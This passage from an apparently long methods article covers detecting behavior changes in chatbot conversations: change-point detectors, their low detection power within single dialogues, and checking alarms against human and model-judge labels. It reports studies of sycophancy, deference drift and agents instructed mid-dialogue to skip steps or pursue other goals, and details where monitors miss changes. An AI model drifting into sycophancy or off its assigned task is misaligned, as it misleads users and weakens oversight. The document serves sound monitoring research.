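Şenol tested CUSUM, EWMA and Page-Hinkley, along with DDM, which looks for a rising error rate, and ADWIN, which compares older and newer scores within a window of adjustable length. Şenol planned to set the thresholds using the dialogues of constant difficulty, but with the full history, accuracy collapsed in those too, starting in the first few turns, so there was no clean reference period. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5 percent. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11 percent of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

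The collapse did not occur in the versions with summaries, which left only the scheduled changes, but the alarm rules transferred poorly between models. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the changing dialogues for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 constant dialogues for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma.

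Some of these failures came from the monitor's design. It averaged 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't give an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. ADWIN never gave an alarm, because the code left out a variance term. Şenol reports that rerunning the analysis with the term restored did not change any conclusions.

Şenol also tried a faster CUSUM that used turns 1 to 30 as its reference period. When it tracked accuracy, it detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes per model, but thresholds that gave no false alarms for GPT-4o-mini gave 3 false alarms in 12 constant dialogues for Llama. When it tracked coherence, it detected only 5 to 8 changes and usually went off later than the accuracy alarm. Şenol designed this analysis after the main results were known, so its better detection rates need confirmation on new dialogues.

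All three models are old and fairly small by late 2026 standards. For a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, even the hardest questions were too easy for the planned test. Current frontier models may therefore maintain their performance on this task for much longer than 20 turns. The obstacles to monitoring depend less on the model, because they come partly from how little information one conversation contains.

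### How small a change one conversation can reveal

Şenol's formula for the smallest detectable drop, given earlier, follows from comparing two averages. Suppose accuracy is normally 80 percent and the monitor averages the last 20 turns. If the turns are independent, the average has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below 80 percent, at about 65 percent.

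Detecting a drop 80 percent of the time requires the new average accuracy to be another 0.84 standard deviations, or about 9 points, below that threshold. It must therefore be 56 percent or lower, which gives the 24-point drop mentioned earlier.

This calculation assumes a single look at the average. Dividing the 5 percent among the 67 looks from turn 34 to turn 100 raises the smallest detectable drop from 24 to 38 points for one dialogue, and from 10 to 15 points for six pooled dialogues. Autocorrelation raises the smallest detectable drop further because it reduces the effective number of turns. A correlation of 0.3 between neighboring answers raises the single-look figure for one dialogue from 24 to about 33 points.

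In Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, they caught 80 percent of drops within 33 turns of a single dialogue only when accuracy fell by about 50 points. The scheduled changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by just 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Pooling can help a service find out whether its model deteriorates around turn 30 or after an update, but not which user needs help.

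The simulations set their thresholds using 12 quiet streams, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no alarms in 12 independent streams is (1 − f)¹². This equals 5 percent when f is 0.22, so even if none of the 12 gave an alarm, the rate could plausibly be as high as 22 percent. When Şenol pooled the real dialogues in groups of six, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two quiet groups, and one of the four gave a false alarm. Even if neither of a model's two quiet groups gave an alarm, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 78 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent would take 59 quiet groups without an alarm, or 354 dialogues.

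## Checking detections against human judgments

Calibrating a threshold on conversations where the chatbot's behavior doesn't change limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that an alarm corresponds to a change a person would recognize. The scores may have moved because of a quirk of the judge. To check, the analyst asks people to read transcripts and mark the changes they see, then compares their marks with the detector's alarms.

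### What readers mark

Human judges should look for changes in the conversation text, without seeing the scores or alarms. In many change-point studies, people instead look at a plot of the numbers. That tests whether an algorithm finds the steps a person would see in the plot, but not whether the scores describe the behavior.

For each transcript, a reader decides whether the behavior changed and, if so, at which turn the new behavior began and the direction and size of the change. For a gradual change, the reader marks a range of turns. In *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022), readers looked for changes of mood in posts on TalkLife, a peer-support network. They marked the first post of a sudden switch or the peak of a gradual escalation, then the range of posts that belonged to that change.

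The instructions also have to say what to compare each turn with. *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023) describes guidelines under which readers looked for a change from the recent past. This comparison works for sudden switches but, like a moving baseline, may miss slow drift. To catch drift, readers should compare each turn with the opening turns.

The size of a change is harder to judge than its direction. In *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy over several turns, trained raters gave the same severity on a 4-point scale only 53 to 55 percent of the time. They were within one point of each other 92 to 95 percent of the time, but random ratings would be that close 62.5 percent of the time. Most readers can probably judge size no more finely than small, medium or large.

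Whether readers see later turns depends on what the analyst wants to check. If the analyst is checking a live monitor, the software can reveal one turn at a time and record when the reader would first raise an alarm. If the analyst is checking an analysis of a finished transcript, the reader sees all of it and marks where the change began. The same reader can do both, in that order. Someone reading the example series as a conversation might raise the alarm at turn 9 and later place the change at turn 7, which gives a human detection delay of two turns to compare with the monitor's.

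Hiding the experimental condition from judges is difficult. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed the prompts that distinguished three conditions before judge models scored 27 conversations. A classifier could still identify the condition from the chatbot's wording 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Human readers may notice the same clues.

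Readers also need practice on examples with known answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), six volunteers completed a short calibration set with immediate feedback before judging whether a model switched strategies partway through its written reasoning. They were not told which model had written each text or whether its answer was right.

Having every reader mark every transcript takes a lot of work. *ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) used partial overlap instead. Three people rated 175 conversations together, each pair rated another 100, and each person rated 125 alone. This produced 1,500 ratings of 850 conversations, and the study measured agreement on the 175 that all three people rated. For comparison, a power analysis cited in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gave a minimum of 113 items with three raters.

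### Reading transcripts without alarms

Reading only the transcripts that raised an alarm shows how many alarms were false, but not how many changes the detector missed. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and readers check 100 conversations with alarms and 100 without. They find a change in 60 of the conversations with alarms and 2 of those without. Scaled up to all 10,000 conversations, that is 300 detected changes and 190 missed ones, so the detector caught about 61 percent of the changes.

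That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two transcripts. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 100 is 0.2 to 7 percent, so the monitor may have caught between 31 and 93 percent of the changes. The analyst can improve the estimate by reading more quiet transcripts, especially those that came close to the threshold, and weighting each by the inverse of its chance of selection.

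Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, faced this problem with alerts about software speed. Engineers had added alerts by hand to 6.8 percent of the alert groups, which shows that the automatic system missed some changes. The true number of misses is probably higher, since engineers who trust the system may not look for them. Besbes and colleagues therefore had engineers mark randomly chosen series with the alerts removed, because using the existing alerts as reference labels would have favored the existing method.

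### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers can agree on almost every turn simply because most turns contain no change. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader had placed the same number of marks at random. *Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to more readers, and *Krippendorff's alpha* also handles missing labels and ordered scales.

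Suppose two readers each mark 5 changes in a 100-turn conversation and have 3 in common. They agree on 96 turns, but chance would give 90.5, so κ is 0.58. If they mark the same 5 changes but always one turn apart, they agree on 90 turns and κ is −0.05, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

Exact-turn agreement is therefore too strict even for sudden changes, and much too strict for gradual ones. If deference rises steadily from turn 7 to turn 12, one reader may reasonably mark the first hint of it and another the first reply that seems clearly deferential. It is better to calculate kappa for whether each conversation changed at all, and to measure agreement on location separately with some tolerance.

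Raw percent agreement can also make a labeling scheme look more reliable than it is. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labeled 48 interactions. Pairwise agreement on one criterion was 80.6 percent, but alpha was only 0.46. On another, agreement was 87.5 percent and alpha was 0.72.

A low kappa also needs explaining. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a majority of readers rated 82 percent of simulated user turns as natural, but kappa was 0.057. The study attributes the low kappa mainly to fine gradations in the ratings. But the share of turns that individual readers called natural ranged from 12 to 100 percent, so readers also differed widely in what they counted as natural.

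### Scoring the detector's marks

Suppose readers of a 36-turn conversation agree on changes at turns 7 and 20, and the detector marks turns 9, 20 and 31. *Boundary F1* counts a match when a detector's mark falls within a chosen tolerance of a reader's mark, and uses each mark only once:

F1 = 2 × matches / (readers' marks + detector's marks).

With a tolerance of one turn, only turn 20 matches, so F1 is 2/5, or 0.4. Raising the tolerance to two turns also matches the mark at turn 9 to the change at turn 7, which doubles F1 to 0.8. The detector hasn't changed, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without the tolerance.

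*Pk* avoids a sharp cutoff. It is the fraction of pairs of turns, k turns apart, for which the readers' marks and the detector's marks differ on whether the two turns belong to the same segment. Usually k is half the average length of the readers' segments. Here k is 6, which gives 30 pairs. The marks differ on 10 of those pairs, so Pk is 0.33, where 0 is perfect. The late mark at turn 9 accounts for 4 of the differences and the false one at turn 31 for the other 6.

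*WindowDiff* compares the number of boundaries between the two turns instead. It is also 0.33 here, but the measures differ when marks are close together. If the false mark were at turn 22 rather than 31, Pk would fall to 0.20, because most pairs that span turn 22 also span the real change at turn 20. WindowDiff would stay at 0.33. Both measures give less weight to errors near the start and end of a conversation because fewer pairs span them.

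*Segment overlap*, or covering, compares the stretches between the marks. van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, define it as

C = (1/T) Σ |A| × max J(A, A′),

where T is the number of turns, A is a reader's segment with |A| turns, and A′ is a detector's segment. J is the number of turns the two share divided by the number in either. The readers' segments have 6, 13 and 17 turns, and their best overlaps are 6/8, 11/13 and 11/17. Covering is therefore 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a detector that marks nothing. This is the best of these measures when the analyst cares more about which turns belong to the new regime than about the exact boundary.

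When the tolerance is wide, a detector can score well by marking many turns, or a few well-spaced ones. The table compares the detector with rules that mark turns without using the conversation.

| Rule | F1 within 1 turn | F1 within 2 turns | F1 within 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: turns 9, 20, 31 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four equal segments: turns 10, 19, 28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Every fifth turn: 3, 8, … 33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
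| Three random turns (average) | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Marking every fifth turn puts a mark within two turns of each real change, so recall (the share of real changes detected) is perfect, but precision (the share of marks that are correct) is only 2/7. Dividing the conversation into four equal parts does as well as the detector at a tolerance of either one turn or five turns. That is partly luck, but it shows why one conversation is weak evidence and why an evaluation needs such baselines.

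Change-point benchmarks often allow an error of up to five time steps, which is reasonable for series with hundreds of points. In the 12-turn example series, allowing an error of five turns around turn 7 would make every possible answer count as correct.

### How well people agree on change points

Van den Burg and Williams created the Turing Change Point Dataset, the standard collection of human-marked series. It contains 37 real series, such as oil prices and the flow of the Nile, averaging about 328 points each. Five people marked the changes in each series on a plot without names, dates or values. The researchers secretly added five simulated series to check the annotators. One had no change, and all five annotators correctly marked none. In two of the others, they all placed the change within three steps, but when the series had a repeating cycle, two of the five saw no change.

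The detectors did less well. With default settings, binary segmentation had the highest average F1 on single-variable series, at 0.70. A rule that never reports a change scored 0.65, and no detector was significantly better than that. Choosing the best settings for each series raised the top score to 0.89, but this requires knowing the human judgments in advance.

Reporting nothing scores high partly because van den Burg and Williams count the first point of every series as a change that everyone has found, which avoids dividing by zero. If every reader marks one real change, a detector that marks nothing has perfect precision and a recall of one half, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An analyst who uses their scoring code for short conversations should report this baseline.

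The same convention can make readers seem to agree more than they do. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, had experts mark changes in 1,154 series of software measurements, with five readers per series. Readers had an average F1 of 0.87 when each was scored against the other four. But they marked 5,815 distinct changes in total, of which only 1,938 were marked by three readers and 618 by all five.

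Readers can have a high average F1 even when no two of them mark the same change. Suppose one of five readers marks a single change in a series and the other four mark none. Under van den Burg and Williams's convention, their average F1 is 0.88. It is therefore more informative to report how many changes were marked by one reader, by two, and so on.

Changes seem harder to mark in text than in plots. In the TalkLife study by Tsakalidis and colleagues, three readers saw each user's whole timeline, and the 500 timelines contained 18,702 posts. All three readers agreed on 8 percent of the posts that at least one of them labeled a sudden switch, and on 19 percent of those that at least one labeled a gradual escalation. Requiring only two of the three to agree raised these figures to 30 and 50 percent.

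Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues repeated the exercise with four readers and Reddit posts in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (2022). All four readers agreed on 13 percent of switches and 12 percent of escalations. Nine teams built systems to find the changes. The best system had an F1 of 0.66 on posts in escalations but only 0.38 on posts in switches, which were rarer. The labels may explain part of that gap, since no system can reliably reproduce labels that readers dispute.

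These readers marked changes in people. Few published studies seem to have asked readers to find, without hints, the turn where a chatbot's behavior changed. More often, people rate whole conversations. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, eight evaluators rated the stability of 12-turn conversations from 1 to 5. Such ratings can't show whether a detector found the right turn.

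Other studies have people label single messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), three raters judged whether messages endorsed a delusion, and their agreement (kappa) on chatbot messages was 0.60. A change-point method could use such labels, but the raters don't mark where the behavior changed.

### Planting changes at known turns

An analyst can also create conversations in which the change happens at a known turn. In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemma 4 31B play a customer and a service agent. They then replayed each dialogue with the same random seed, which reproduced the opening almost word for word. Just before a chosen turn, they gave the agent a new instruction, such as to skip steps or pursue a different goal.

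Thirty volunteers checked 428 of these conversations. When told which instruction the agent had received, they confirmed its effect in 91 percent of the altered conversations. They also wrongly confirmed the effect of a decoy instruction in 8 percent of the normal ones. They placed the start of the new behavior at exactly the planted turn in 67 percent of cases, and within one turn of it in 77 percent.

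This is good evidence that the planted changes were visible where they were supposed to be. The volunteers knew what to look for, so their judgments don't measure how well people find changes unaided. A quarter of the changes also came at the agent's first turn, so there was no earlier behavior to compare them with.

A baseline that always named the first message missed the planted turn by 5.6 messages on average, counting each message separately. Five language models that read the whole dialogue without the intended procedure missed by 4.5 to 6.5 messages. Simple detectors that had learned the usual order of steps from normal dialogues missed by only about 2 messages, but they raised false alarms in 12 to 16 percent of normal dialogues.

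Planted changes can be unrealistically easy to detect. The altered dialogues in *DialFork* averaged 21 messages and the normal ones about 16, so length alone helps distinguish them. *Beyond Continuity* planted changes of topic by joining the openings of different conversations. Adding a phrase that signaled the switch raised one small model's F1 for detecting it from 0.55 to 0.77 on casual chats. A detector tuned on such material may learn to recognize where the conversations were joined.

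The analyst can replay some conversations with an added instruction that shouldn't affect the behavior. Any extra alarms in these replays are caused by the editing itself. To imitate drift, the analyst can generate a growing share of replies under the instruction that changes the behavior, over, say, ten turns. The change then has no single correct location, so segment overlap is a better measure than boundary F1.

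### When a judge supplies the reference labels

Labels from a model judge are practical to collect for thousands of conversations, but they can make validation circular. If the judge that supplies the reference change points and the judge that supplies the scores share a bias, such as mistaking long replies for deferential ones, the detector and the reference labels can agree perfectly on a change that never happened. The medical-consultation study described earlier is open to this error because it used GPT-5.4's phases to check regimes based on another model's scores.

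Using judges from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, points out that agreement among judges shows that they are reliable but not that they are right. Judges can also disagree a lot. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, replacing the judge changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the number of turns it could see.

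The circularity is worse when a judge interprets the whole conversation before labeling its turns. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 first read each conversation in full to identify its phases and turning points, then labeled the turns in chunks. If the first reading informed the labels, a change-point method applied to them could recover the turning points Claude had already chosen. A human reviewer checked whether a sample of the labels fit the definitions, but people who see a plausible label first are likely to accept it.

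Human checks should be independent and large enough to detect serious errors. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a model labeled each turn of an assistant's conversations for drift from the assistant's assigned task, and a co-author labeled 12 new conversations without seeing the model's labels. This kept the co-author's judgments independent, but 12 conversations can reveal only gross errors.

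The question that checkers answer also has to match the claim being tested. Readers of the *ConvoDrift* data agreed closely, with an average alpha of 0.88 across seven criteria. But the drift label records whether the user asked for a change of tone, and in one published example a turn is marked as drift even though the style of the reply doesn't change. Agreement on that label is therefore weak evidence that readers can spot an unrequested change.

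Comparing a judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another can favor the judge. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, GPT-4o matched the majority of three annotators on 81.5 percent of responses, while the annotators agreed with one another only 75.2 percent of the time. These figures don't show that GPT-4o is more reliable than a person, because a majority vote removes some individual errors. If the labels were yes-or-no, a typical annotator would have matched the majority about 88 percent of the time, although that majority includes the annotator's own vote.

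*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares the judge with each annotator separately, which is fairer. Kappa for whether an answer was sycophantic was 0.90 to 0.93 between the judge and individual annotators, and 0.86 to 0.87 between annotators.

A measure that doesn't involve a judge is another good check. Ding and colleagues counted hedging phrases, expressions of preference, dashes and line breaks in the replies from their coding sessions. The judge more often scored the replies that differed most on these counts as drifted. This makes it unlikely that the shift existed only in the judge's scores, but the formatting may have influenced those scores.

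### What disagreement reveals

If five readers place a change at turns 18, 20, 20, 21 and 24, the behavior probably changed around turn 20, perhaps gradually. The analyst should keep all five marks and check whether the detector's range of plausible turns overlaps them. If three readers mark turn 7 and two mark turn 20, the average is about turn 12, which no reader marked. The two groups may have noticed different changes or applied different definitions.

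Some disagreement comes from how a category is defined. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, annotators agreed closely on whether sycophancy had occurred (κ = 0.87), but much less on the type of drift in the model's reasoning (κ = 0.35 to 0.46). In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), one person labeled the same 65 turns twice. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.40 for "thinking aloud" and at least 0.84 for every other category. If someone can't reproduce their own labels, the definition probably needs work, and missing those labels shouldn't count against a detector.

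Readers also differ in sensitivity. The only native English speaker in the TalkLife study marked almost twice as many switches as either of the other readers, and many of those switches were subtle. A majority vote discards changes that only the most attentive reader noticed. Besbes and colleagues instead accepted every reader's marks, counting a detection as correct if it fell within five points of any of them. Some of the Mozilla engineers marked one or two changes per series and others as many as 14, so the most sensitive reader largely determined precision.

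An analyst can avoid both problems by scoring the detector against each reader separately and reporting the spread of scores. If the detector's F1 is 0.8 against one reader and 0.3 against another, the next step is to reread the passages where those two readers disagree.
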